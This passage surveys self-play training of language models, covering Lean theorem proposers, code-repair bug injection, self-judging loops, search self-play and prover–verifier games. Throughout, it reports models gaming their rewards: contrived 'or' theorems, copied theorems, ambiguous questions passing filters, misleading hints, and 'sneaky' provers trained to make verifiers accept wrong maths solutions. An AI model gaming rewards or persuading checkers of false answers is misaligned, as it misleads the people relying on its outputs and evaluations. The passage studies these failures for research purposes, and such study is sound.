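Suppose the solver proves an invented theorem in two of its eight attempts, so R_solve is 0.75. If the guide rates the theorem 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy, R_guide is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before the program rescales the rewards in each batch. If the complexity rating were 3, the reward would be zero however relevant the theorem was. Because the factors multiply, the proposer can't make up for a convoluted theorem by making it harder.

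### Correct proofs of contrived theorems

Bailey and colleagues repeated the training without the guide's factor, so the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty. After about 4 million model outputs, the invented theorems began to change. The share of theorems whose conclusions joined several statements with "or" rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. With the guide, both measures stayed close to the targets' values.

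In one published example, the target is about side lengths. With the guide, the proposer wrote a version that assumes the sides are in a particular order, a natural case to prove first. Without the guide, it wrote a convoluted string of alternatives.

The paper doesn't explain why the proposer settled on "or". The likely reason is that adding parts to an "or" statement can make it harder to prove but can't make a true theorem false, since only one part has to be true. For example, a theorem might say that for every whole number n above 7, either n is prime, or n + 3 is a square, or n² is greater than 50. The last part is always true and easy to prove, but the solver has to find it among the distractions. With enough of them, the solver will sometimes fail, and the proposer will be rewarded for difficulty even though the mathematics is trivial.

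Without the guide, the solver had many more solvable problems to practise on, but it proved fewer targets. Lean ensured that every proof in the training data was correct, but a proof checker doesn't test whether a theorem is worth proving. Filters on executable tasks have the same limitation, because a program can have one definite output and still be useless for training the solver.

### How much the guide helped

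To compare runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets the solver had proved at least once, then used it to estimate the maximum share each run was approaching.

| Proposer | Sees a target | Guide | Estimated ceiling or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | Yes | 67.1% |
| Trained | Yes | No | 65.5% |
| Frozen | Yes | No | Below both runs above, but better than no invented theorems |
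| Trained | No | No | No better than no invented theorems |

The first two ceilings differ by only 1.6 points. When the researchers refitted the guided run's curve to random halves of its data, the estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The observed difference is larger, but the threshold is lenient. If both ceilings are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Dropping the last 30% of the guided run's data also lowered its ceiling by 1.6%. Refitting one run's data can't show how much a repeat run would differ.

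The guided solver was ahead throughout training, which is better evidence than the extrapolation. The guide clearly changed which theorems the proposer wrote and probably helped the solver a little.

Showing the proposer a target mattered more than using the guide. The guided run had a ceiling 7% higher than a solver trained on the targets alone, and most of this gain remained without the guide. The gain disappeared when the proposer also stopped seeing targets, although it still wrote plenty of difficult theorems. The targets come from outside the model, so they provide an external reference for choosing problems, much as Lean does for checking proofs.

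The frozen proposer had no guide because the guide's scores affect only the proposer's training. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen proposer could write, which left it with less useful practice. Even a proposer that drifted into contrived problems was better than the frozen one.

The proposer also depends on variety in the solver's attempts. In another run, the researchers trained the solver with CISPO, a method similar to GRPO. The solver's attempts at a theorem became almost identical, so usually either all eight succeeded or none did. Both outcomes give the proposer no reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from, and the solver's performance ceiling was about the same as when it trained with CISPO without invented theorems.

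After 6.3 million outputs, the small model trained with the full method had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, which had trained for many rounds on those same targets and got credit for any it had ever proved. The small model was also still proving new theorems late in training, which is more informative. By 8 million outputs, it had proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the solver trained without invented theorems never proved, though that solver's run had stopped at 4 million.

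### Where the guide's standards came from

People shaped the guide's standards, although the paper presents the method as a model guiding itself. During a long test run, the researchers repeatedly read the problems the proposer invented, identified flaws and rewrote the guide's prompt to mark such problems down. The final rubric lists two or three unrelated "or" clauses as a reason for a complexity rating of 3, which reduces the score to zero.

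This makes it harder to tell how well a guide would handle a failure that nobody had anticipated. The two published measures of contrived problems, "or" conclusions and length, are close to what the rubric already penalises, so they might not have detected problems that were contrived in a different way. A short program could also have counted the "or" clauses, but the experiment doesn't compare the guide with one.

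In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) had earlier trained a Lean proposer on conjectures that the current solver could barely prove. Their solver proved 28.5% of a large set of statements, compared with 13.1% for the previous best method. STP also needed a filter to remove inelegant conjectures. When Bailey and colleagues ran STP on their own targets, their method overtook it after about a million outputs, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute this to the guide.

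Bailey's group doubts that a frozen guide would be enough for the hardest problems, because the invented theorems that help most change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on which invented theorems were soon followed by a proof of the target. Lean's checks would then provide evidence about the questions as well as the answers. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) already uses a standard that changes with the solver. Part of the proposer's reward comes from comparing the structure of its optimisation problems with that of problems the current solver finds moderately difficult. This also did better than a reward based on the solver's success rate.

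### Keeping invented bugs realistic

Programming has a similar problem, because a test can show that a program is broken but not that anyone would make that mistake. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct both to put bugs into correct programs, as the proposer, and to repair them, as the solver, with the same weights in both roles. The proposer's reward is 1 if one to three of the solver's four repairs pass the tests, −0.2 if all or none do, and −1 if the bug is invalid.

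With only this reward, the solver got better and then worse at fixing realistic bugs, while it kept improving on the bugs the proposer invented. Choi and colleagues therefore collected 900 reference bugs from training tasks that were not in the test. People made a quarter of these by deliberately breaking correct code. Another quarter were faulty model-written programs that people had edited, and the rest were unedited mistakes by two language models.

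The researchers sometimes gave the solver one of these reference bugs in place of an invented one. They also gave the proposer a small bonus when its edit resembled the reference edits more closely than its recent output had. They measured this resemblance with a separate model that represents code as numerical vectors.

| Share of bugs fixed | Human bugs | Human-edited model code | Qwen 7B mistakes | GPT-OSS-20B mistakes | Average |
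|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Ordinary self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

Neither measure helped much alone. Giving the solver reference bugs raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the similarity bonus raised it to 30.9%. Together they raised it to 36.1%. Most of the improvement was on mistakes by language models. On human bugs, anchoring added only 1.3 points, or about two of the 127 test bugs. When the reference bugs came only from people, the solver fixed 67.5% of human bugs but only 11% to 12% of the models' mistakes. The anchor evidently steers training towards the kinds of bug it contains, so developers need to choose it with the intended use in mind.

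Choi and colleagues also tested whether sharing weights caused the drift. Giving the two roles separate weights didn't help: the average fell from 20.9% to 19.6% under ordinary self-play, and from 35.5% to 34.8% with the anchor. The paper doesn't explain why ordinary self-play scored so much lower here than in the main results. The lack of improvement fits the Lean experiment, where the proposer and solver had separate weights and the problems still became contrived. In both cases the reward for difficulty seems to be the cause.

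### Paying for a problem's effect on the solver

A more direct approach is to reward a problem for what the solver would learn from it. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates this from gradients, which describe how a small change in each of the solver's weights would affect its loss on a problem. Let g be the gradient for an invented problem with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient for a set of reference problems. If the solver takes a small training step of size η on the invented problem, its loss on the reference problems falls by about η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and doesn't depend on how large they are.

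The first test used the training loop of Absolute Zero, with 32 maths problems and their known solutions as the reference. The proposer never saw these problems. Over three runs, average accuracy was 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on maths than with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, but the maths scores varied between runs by about as much as the gain. Computing the gradients also takes time, and when both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the advantage was about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on maths.

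In the second test, which used Bailey's 3,323 Lean theorems, the proposer wrote variations on theorems that the solver had already proved. The reference for each variation was the solver's proof of the original. Copying a theorem was the best way to match its gradient, and the proposer soon learned to do this. By round 75, near copies made up 96% of the invented theorems that qualified for a reward. In an earlier check, more than three-quarters were identical to the original except for the names.

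The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor that falls to zero as the wording of the two theorems becomes the same, and copying almost stopped. After 150 rounds the solver had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 under a difficulty reward, and it reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. With one run per method, a lead of 21 targets could easily be chance. The clearer result is that the proposer could earn high rewards by copying, which taught the solver almost nothing new, even though the reward was meant to measure what the solver would learn.

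### A map of theorems

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when a proposer and solver can keep adding to the set of known theorems. They represent theorems as points on a map. A link joins two theorems only if every solver of the type under study has a similar chance of proving both. The proposer starts from a known theorem and follows a random link to another.

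Suppose the solver proves a theorem at least 50% of the time, and success rates on linked theorems differ by at most 25 percentage points. The solver then proves each linked theorem at least 25% of the time, so a few attempts will usually produce a proof that the checker accepts. That proof joins the training data, and in the next round the solver can move on to theorems one link further away.

Whether this leads to rapid growth depends on the shape of the map. Chen and Li assume that, for any finite group of theorems, at least a fraction 1/κ of the links from its members lead outside the group. Let ε be the share of each round's training theorems that the solver fails to learn. If ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems it can prove after t rounds is at least a constant times

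((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t).

If half of the links lead outside, κ is 2. With ε at 5%, this lower bound grows by about 18% per round.

But a solver could meet the bound by proving ever longer pieces of arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few links of something the solver can prove. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, but one solver's theorems are all in a single cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second solver has more theorems within reach.

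They also design a proposer that looks a few links ahead and prefers neighbours that lead to different parts of the map. On an idealised map of tight clusters, each containing M theorems and connected to r other clusters, their guarantee for how quickly this proposer spreads out is better than the guarantee for random moves by a factor of roughly M/r². The advantage is large when clusters are big and have few connections, because random moves then mostly stay inside one cluster.

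The measure rewards variety, which isn't quite the same as value, since a contrived theorem can lie far from everything else on the map. The theory also leaves out the feedback that caused trouble in the Lean experiment, because its proposer follows a fixed rule and doesn't respond to the current solver.

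## Open-ended questions: proposer, solver and judge from one model

Lean can check a proof and software tests can check a bug fix, but no such tool can decide whether an explanation is clear or advice is sound. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the model itself as the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to act as proposer, solver and judge with a single set of weights, on subjects from mathematics to general knowledge. The judge scores both questions and answers without a reference solution.

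### Three rewards and one update

The proposer writes a question, sometimes by modifying an earlier one, and the solver answers it five times. The judge writes an analysis of the question and of each answer, then gives a mark out of ten, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. Its instructions cap the mark at 3 for an answer with any factual error and for a question that nobody could solve. The rewards are:

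- proposer: (mark for the question + difficulty + format) / 3, where difficulty is 1 minus the average mark for the answers;
- solver: (mark for the answer + format) / 2;
- judge: format only.

The format score is 1 if the reply contains exactly one correctly tagged question, answer or mark, 0.5 if it contains several, and 0 if it contains none. The judge therefore gets full reward for any reply with exactly one correctly tagged mark, even if the mark is wrong.

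A proposer rewarded only for difficulty could earn that reward by writing unsolvable questions. Chen's group therefore added a mark for the question itself, and a question enters the training pool only if that mark is at least 0.7.

| Question | Mark for the question | Average mark for the answers | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Sound and hard | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.87 |
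| Unsolvable, and the judge notices | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Unsolvable, and the judge doesn't notice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 |

The proposer earns the highest reward for an unsolvable question that the judge rates as sound. Even when the judge detects the flaw, the question earns slightly more than a sound, easy one. The filter then keeps the flawed question out of the pool but doesn't reduce the proposer's reward.

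At each step, the program standardises the rewards within each role, as GRPO does within a group of answers. It then updates the shared weights once, using the gradients from all three roles.

### How the judge could drift

This scheme doesn't directly reward the judge for being lenient. The gradient of a self-judging loop has two terms, but only the generator term is present here, and standardising the rewards cancels any leniency that applies equally to every answer. However, the scheme doesn't reward the judge for accuracy either, and the judge's standards could still change in at least two ways.

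The format reward could accidentally make the judge more approving if long, critical analyses run on and omit the mark more often than short, approving ones. This pressure ends once every reply contains exactly one mark, because the judge's rewards are then all equal and standardise to zero.

From then on, the judge changes only as a side effect of training the other two roles. In Chen and Pan's image experiment, where a stop-gradient also removed the judge term, such side effects were enough to ruin the shared judge. A penalty for moving away from the starting model might have slowed such changes, but Multi-Agent Evolve doesn't have one.

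Mistakes can also accumulate in the question pool. If the judge accepts an unsound question, the solver practises on it and the proposer may base new questions on it. One published question that received a high score asks which of four salt-water mixtures is best for a sore throat, given that the pH should stay neutral. Two of the mixtures contain baking soda, which is alkaline, and the question gives no clear basis for choosing between them.

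Chen and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy during training. They take the pool's steady growth as a sign that the questions stayed good, but the judge controls what enters the pool, so a judge that had become lenient would produce the same growth. Their measure of difficulty is also ambiguous, because it rises if the questions get harder, if they stop making sense, or if the judge gets stricter. In Zhou's maths experiment, the pass rate was 94% while accuracy was 20%, and only comparison with a hidden answer key exposed the gap.

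### What the benchmarks show

The benchmark results are better evidence, because they depend on known answers. Software tests graded the programs, and a separate 70-billion-parameter model compared the other answers with the correct ones. The average over 22 benchmarks rose by 4.54 points, from 55.33 to 59.87, which is given as 4.54% in the paper's abstract.

This result came from the best of four settings. The pool began with 967 questions from existing datasets, without their answers, and the proposer modified a question from the pool half of the time. The average was 57.11 when it always modified an existing question and 58.18 when it never did. With only 16 seed questions, all written by the model, the average was 58.51, slightly above Absolute Zero's 57.72 on the same base model.

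| Version of the best setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.33 |
| Full method | 59.87 |
| No format reward | 59.44 |
| No training as proposer | 57.90 |
| No training as solver | 57.79 |
| No training as judge | 57.24 |
| No filter on questions | 56.15 |

Removing the judge's training lowered performance by 2.63 points, which seems a lot for a reward that concerns only format. The comparison doesn't show whether a changing judge is better than a fixed one, because the judge in that run still changed whenever the other roles trained. Testing this would require using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge.

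The run without solver training is just as surprising, because it kept more than half of the improvement although the model never received a reward for answering a question. Writing questions and critiques may exercise some of the same skills as answering. The differences between runs may also be partly chance, since the paper reports no repeat runs and four of the five ablations fall within the range of the four full settings. Removing the filter caused a larger loss, almost all of it on the eight benchmarks unlike the seed questions, where the average fell from 43.96 to 33.14.

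*SPELL*, which also puts three roles in one model, rewards its verifier for more than format. The questioner reads some documents and writes a question with a reference answer, and the verifier judges eight times whether a response means the same as that answer. Each verdict earns a reward if it matches the majority of the eight. A verifier that accepted every response would always earn this reward, so *SPELL* trains it mostly on cases where the majority agrees with a simple text search for the reference answer. The documents therefore provide some outside evidence, although the same model wrote the reference. The responder's reward is less well protected, because the responder earns it if either the search or the majority accepts its answer.

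### A contest with something in common

Language Self-Play, from Kuba and colleagues, began as a pure contest between two roles of one model. For a question q and an answer a with reward R(q, a), the game is

min over the proposer, max over the solver, of the average of R(q, a).

The solver receives a reward R for each answer to a question q, and the proposer's reward is −V(q), where V(q) is the average of R over the solver's answers. Kuba's group then added a quality score, Q, from a frozen copy of the starting model. The solver's reward became R + Q, and the proposer's became −V(q) plus the average of Q. The two rewards now add up, on average, to twice the quality score, because R and −V(q) cancel.

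The quality score has seven points. Two depend only on whether the request has an identifiable task and whether it is clear and specific. These should be the same for every answer to a request, so they cancel when the program compares the solver's answers and mainly affect the proposer. The other five depend on how clear, complete and pleasing the response is. As in the rubric of Yuan and colleagues, no point depends explicitly on truth.

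Without the quality score, some runs ended in the nonsense and unwanted Python code described earlier. The score made less difference to the benchmark results. Kuba's group trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval. The comparison allowed ties, and they put the original model's win rate against itself at one third. The pure contest, without the quality score, had a win rate of 40.1%, compared with 40.6% for the version with the score and 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts.

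The two versions differed more when self-play continued from the model already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The pure contest lowered its win rate slightly, to 40.0%, while the version with the quality score raised it to 43.1%, a difference of about 25 requests out of 805. Much of the improvement was in open-ended conversation, and results on typical chatbot queries got worse.

R came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data, so the main judge in these experiments was external. The choice of judge mattered, because with an older reward model from OpenAssistant, the reward rose during training but AlpacaEval scores did not.

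The published questions also became stranger as training went on. After 500 iterations, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could reach a depth of 100 metres using one scuba tank. The solver's answer gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but the correct figure is about 11 times.

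### Checking that a question has an answer

A filter can exclude bad questions that a quality score would only discourage. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) uses such a filter for models that answer questions with a search engine. The proposer receives a known answer, such as Castle Drogo, searches Wikipedia for related facts, and writes a question that should lead to that answer. The solver then searches for the answer and receives a reward of 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over five attempts.

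This contest alone would reward a proposer for questions that don't lead to the given answer. So before the contest, a solver receives all the documents the proposer found and tries to answer without searching. If the solver fails, the program discards the question. Lu's group describes this step as cooperation because both roles must succeed for the question to count. They first tried making it part of the reward, but training was inefficient, so they used it only as a filter.

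The proposer got past the filter by writing an ambiguous question. Given the answer "Otis Williams", it searched for the name and wrote the question "Temptations singer". A solver given documents mostly about Williams produces the expected answer, so the question passes the filter. With all of Wikipedia available, the solver may just as reasonably name another member of the group, and in one published attempt it answered "David Ruffin". The proposer therefore still earns a reward for difficulty.

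Lu's group made this harder by mixing documents from other searches into the test. A vague question is then more likely to have several possible answers, and the proposer can't predict which documents will appear.

| Filter | Simpler questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| No unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
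| 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The filter clearly helped on the simpler questions. On multi-step questions, only the version with four unrelated documents did much better than no filter. Its lead may be partly luck, because the versions with one and seven unrelated documents did so much worse.

The full method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 41.5 to 49.5. Training only the proposer gave 41.7. Training only the solver gave only 44.2, because the solver soon mastered the questions a fixed proposer could write.

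Changing the proposer's reward for an invalid question from 0 to −0.1 made the share of valid questions fall almost to zero. Most early questions were invalid, so the penalty mainly pushed the proposer away from what it had been writing. Its output became more random, which made valid questions even rarer. The solver's reward still kept rising, because it was practising on an old stock of questions.

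The method uses a good deal of outside evidence, although Lu and colleagues describe it as free of supervision. The 50,000 known answers came from public training sets, and the documents came from Wikipedia. To save time, they also used a separate model with 32 billion parameters as the filter's default solver. The results therefore support checking questions against evidence, but they don't show that a small model could do the checking itself.

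### Labels that don't depend on the judge

*J-Zero* trains its judge on pairs of answers ranked by how the model produced them. The proposer and solver start as copies of one base model, and the judge is a separate network. In each iteration, the proposer trains first and the solver second, both against a fixed judge, and then the judge trains on two kinds of answer pair.

For the first kind of pair, the solver and the proposer both answer a question that the solver hasn't trained on. The solver's answer is labeled better because the solver is rewarded for good answers, and the proposer only for hard questions. For the second kind, the proposer splits the question into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the proposer combines the results. This combined answer is labeled better than the solver's direct answer. The judge trains on the pairs with the same logistic loss as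 SPIN, applied to the difference between its scores for the two answers.

Because the judge's own marks don't determine the labels, training can't reinforce its errors the way it did when Chen and Pan retrained their image judge on its own labels. Training also uses equal numbers of the two kinds of pair. The solver's direct answers are better in the first kind and worse in the second, so the judge gains nothing from favouring the solver's usual style.

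Both orderings are only assumptions. The researchers tested them by showing Claude Opus 4.8 the pairs from every iteration, presenting each pair in both orders and excluding ties.

| Pair | Label agrees with Claude, iteration 1 | Later iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's answer over proposer's | 87.9% | falls to about 66% |
| Combined answer over direct answer | 21.1% | above 50% from iteration 4, then about 70–80% |

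The first assumption held throughout, though less strongly as the questions got harder and both roles struggled. The second was wrong about four times out of five at the start, probably because splitting up a question doesn't help a solver that can't yet handle the parts. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 54% of the labels in the first iteration agreed with Claude, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

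As the researchers argue, the judge always has one reliable kind of pair to learn from, but in the first three iterations it also trains on an equal number of pairs in which the worse answer is mostly marked as better. It might be better to leave out the combined answers until they start winning, although finding that point would require an outside judge like the one in this test. The combined answers still helped over the whole run, since removing them lowered the final overall score by 1.64 points, compared with 0.97 for removing the other pairs.

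*J-Zero* also measures the judge's accuracy during training, which *Multi-Agent Evolve* does not. On an independent test, the judge's accuracy improved most on pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style, rising from 85.1% to 89.9%. This suggests that its judgments became less influenced by polished style.

Two sizes of Qwen3 improved more than they did under R-Zero, the better of two alternative methods, by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving after ten iterations, whereas performance under both alternatives peaked after two.

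Only part of these leads comes from training the judge. J-Zero's judge starts as an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, whose developers used people and AI together to select its preference data, and R-Zero has nothing comparable. With this judge frozen, the 4-billion-parameter model had about two-thirds of its lead over R-Zero on checkable tasks and nearly half on open-ended ones. Training the judge added the remaining 1.7 points on checkable tasks and 4.4 on open-ended ones. The paper describes the method as needing no external data, which is accurate for the training loop but not for the initial judge.

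The gains were also much smaller on another model family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

### Hints in place of a judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the judge in *G-Zero*. The proposer writes a question and a short hint, and the solver, a separate model, answers once without the hint and once with it. To teach the solver to do without the hint, DPO then trains it to prefer the hinted answer when it sees only the question.

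The proposer's reward is based on how much its hint changes the solver's view of its first answer. If that answer has T tokens, a₁ to a_T, the measure is

δ = (1/T) Σ [log π(a_t | q, earlier tokens) − log π(a_t | q, h, earlier tokens)],

where π is the solver, q the question and h the hint. If the hint makes no difference, δ is zero. If it halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. In the data that Huang's group used for training, averages were around 0.05, which corresponds to tokens becoming about 5% less probable. Taking the average per token stops the proposer from raising its reward by provoking long answers, and separate penalties discourage long hints and repeated questions.

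Huang's group argue that δ is large only when the question is hard and the hint supplies something the solver lacks. But a misleading hint can also make the first answer less probable. Suppose the solver correctly answers 408 to 17 × 24. The hint "split 24 into 20 and 5" makes 408 less likely and may lead the solver to 425. The proposer then earns a reward for its hint, and DPO trains the solver to prefer 425. The proposer is instructed to give helpful hints, but its reward doesn't depend on whether they help or harm.

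Before training the solver, the program discards the half of the pairs with the largest δ, because hints with very large effects may give the answer away and the resulting answers may be too unlike the solver's normal output to learn from safely. This may also remove some badly misleading hints. However, it keeps many pairs in which the hint changed little, where the label "better" is closer to a guess. The choice of filter had only a small effect. After one round, average scores were between 34.0 and 35.0 under all four filters tested, compared with 33.95 for the untrained model.

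The paper proves a theorem about an idealised version of the method: after enough training, at least one round produces a solver whose shortfall from the best possible one is at most about ε + √η. More varied data reduces ε. The η term measures the harm from pairs in which the hinted answer is actually worse, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the labels are, but Huang and colleagues report no direct check of how often the hinted answer is better. Such a check matters because most of the combined answers in *J-Zero* were worse at first, although it had also seemed obvious that they would be better.

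Two rounds of training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on seven measures from 33.95 to 35.43, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 42.77 to 43.90. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 24.1% to 27.9%. Qwen's fell from 8.9% to 8.5%, even though more than 70% of its training pairs came from advice, writing and other tasks with no checkable answer. Most of Qwen's improvement was in competition maths.

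The typical δ rose in the second round, which Huang's group see as a sign that the proposer had found deeper weaknesses in a stronger solver. More misleading hints would also raise δ, so δ alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

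## Provers and verifiers trained as partners and as opponents

Most of the systems for open-ended questions mixed shared and opposing rewards, so their results can't show which kind trains a judge to check its evidence. Research on prover–verifier games compares the two directly. The prover is a generator that argues a claim is true, and the verifier is the judge. The names come from complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with little computing power.

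### A game with one bit

Suppose a prover knows whether a claim is true and sends the verifier a single bit, 0 or 1. The verifier can't investigate the claim and has to accept or reject it. Half of the claims are true, and both players earn a point whenever the verifier is right.

The prover and verifier can get every claim right by agreeing that 1 means true, or equally well by agreeing that it means false. Neither code involves any evidence, so the verifier is right only because the prover is helping.

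If the prover is instead rewarded only for acceptance, it sends the accepting bit every time. The verifier then accepts every claim, so its accuracy on the half-true set falls to 50% and its false-positive rate rises from zero to 100%, even though it still responds to the bit in the same way. If the verifier then trains as well, it learns to ignore the bit, which is now the same for every claim, and its accuracy stays at 50%. Training against an opponent has exposed the verifier's reliance on the code, but a single bit contains nothing the verifier could check instead.

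This changes when the prover can send a richer message. Suppose each claim is that some number isn't prime, and the prover can send a number. For 391 it can send 17, and the verifier can divide and find that 17 × 23 = 391. For 389, which is prime, no message passes that test. A verifier that divides is right about both numbers, whatever the prover's reward. But division is necessary only when the prover is an opponent, because partners with a common reward could agree that any odd message means "not prime" and score just as well.

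### The same tasks with a partner and with an opponent

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues trained small neural networks on two tasks, using both cooperative and adversarial rewards for the prover. The verifier was always rewarded for giving the right answer. The cooperative prover was rewarded when the verifier was right, and the adversarial prover when the verifier output yes, even if that was wrong. The adversarial game isn't zero-sum, because both players gain when the verifier correctly outputs yes.

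In one task, the prover sees a bit and sends one of 16 symbols, and the verifier has to work out the bit from the symbol. The prover may not send symbol 1 when the bit is 0, or symbol 0 when the bit is 1, but any other symbol is allowed for either bit. Symbol 1 therefore proves that the bit is 1, whereas symbol 7 could only be a code for it. In the other task, a 10 × 10 image contains a red or blue plus sign. The verifier has to name the colour but can look at only part of the image, and the prover tells it where to look.

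A verifier can be accurate during training because the prover's messages reveal the answer, so Anil's group froze each verifier and then tested it. They either kept training the prover to get the verifier to accept or adjusted the messages directly to raise the verifier's acceptance score.

| Task | Attack on the frozen verifier | Precision after adversarial training | Precision after cooperative training |
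|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Symbols | Messages optimised directly | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Coloured plus | Prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Coloured plus | Messages optimised directly | 0.99 | 0.0 |

The table's precision figures make sense if read as specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, which is what the paper calls them elsewhere. Precision normally means the share of accepted claims that are true, and it can't be zero for these verifiers because they all accepted every true claim. Read as specificity, the figures mean that the cooperatively trained verifiers accepted every false claim under attack, while the adversarially trained ones accepted almost none.

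In the image task, the adversarial prover learned to send the location of the plus when the plus was the colour the prover was arguing for. Otherwise, it sent the location of the most misleading patch, which the verifier rejected.

The prover and verifier were separate networks in both conditions, so the study isolates the effect of the reward but can't show what sharing weights would do. The tasks are also tiny and have a perfect check by design.

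### Why an opponent should force real checking

The argument for training them as opponents is that the prover learns to find any message that makes the verifier accept a false claim, and the verifier, whose reward depends on the truth, then learns to reject that message. If this continues for long enough, the verifier accepts only messages that no prover can produce for a false claim, which means it is checking evidence.

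This works only if such messages exist and the verifier can recognise them. The rules of the symbol task guarantee this, but nothing guarantees it for an essay or a piece of advice, where a persuasive case for a bad answer may look just like one for a good answer. The verifier could then end up ignoring the prover, as in the one-bit game, which is safer than trusting a code but makes the prover useless.

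The order in which the players adapt also matters. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game and found that only three allow a reliable protocol as a stable outcome. In the best ones, the verifier commits to a strategy before it sees the claim, and the prover then responds, so the verifier has to choose a strategy that holds up against the prover's best attack. Zhou's frozen maths judge also faced a generator that had adapted to it, but it had not been trained to withstand one.

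When the prover commits first and the verifier responds, the prover does best by revealing nothing. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier accepts. If its messages let the verifier accept true claims with 99% probability and false ones with 1%, its average loss is about 2.3 when half the claims are true. If its messages are uninformative and the verifier accepts every claim with 50% probability, the loss is 0.69. Anil's group call this outcome "flood-the-zone", after the media strategy of spreading so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true.

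When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a good protocol is stable, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover, because neither player can then improve the result by changing strategy alone.

### One prover in two roles

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test at OpenAI, which used models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. The aim was to make solutions legible, meaning easy for a person or a weaker model to check. The verifier was a separate, much smaller model than the prover. One prover wrote solutions in two roles, set by different prompts. It had to get the verifier to accept correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

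The program scored each solution relative to the average for its batch. If the verifier scored a wrong solution 0.8 above average, the prover earned 0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful role. A solution that scored below average earned −1 in either role, so correctness affected the reward only when the verifier found a solution more convincing than average.

Each round began by training a new verifier, from the same starting weights, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers. A new prover then trained against that verifier. Only the verifier's training data changed between rounds, as it included more solutions that had fooled earlier verifiers.

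The verifiers became harder to fool. To check that this didn't depend on the two roles sharing weights, Kirchner's group trained separate sneaky provers to attack them. Against verifiers with about 1% of the prover's training compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. Verifiers with 0.1% remained exploitable until the fourth round. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, while those from a model trained only for correct answers had become long and hard to follow.

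It is less clear how much of the robustness came from the sneaky role. In another experiment, the prover had no assigned role and maximised the verifier's score until its own accuracy collapsed. The researchers then added its right and wrong solutions, correctly labelled, to the next verifier's training data. Verifiers trained this way also became harder to fool, at least by the same kind of attack. Retraining on labelled mistakes evidently provides part of the benefit, even without a prover that is deliberately wrong.

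### When the opponent is too weak or too similar

An opponent can also fail to teach the verifier anything useful. Kirchner's group tried a simpler reward, which equalled the verifier's score when a solution suited the prover's role and a fixed penalty when it didn't. The two roles soon developed distinct styles, and even a very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. Since helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, the verifier could do well by recognising the style. It had learned a code like those in the one-bit game, although one of the provers was supposed to be its opponent. Under the main reward, the styles had become almost indistinguishable by the last round.

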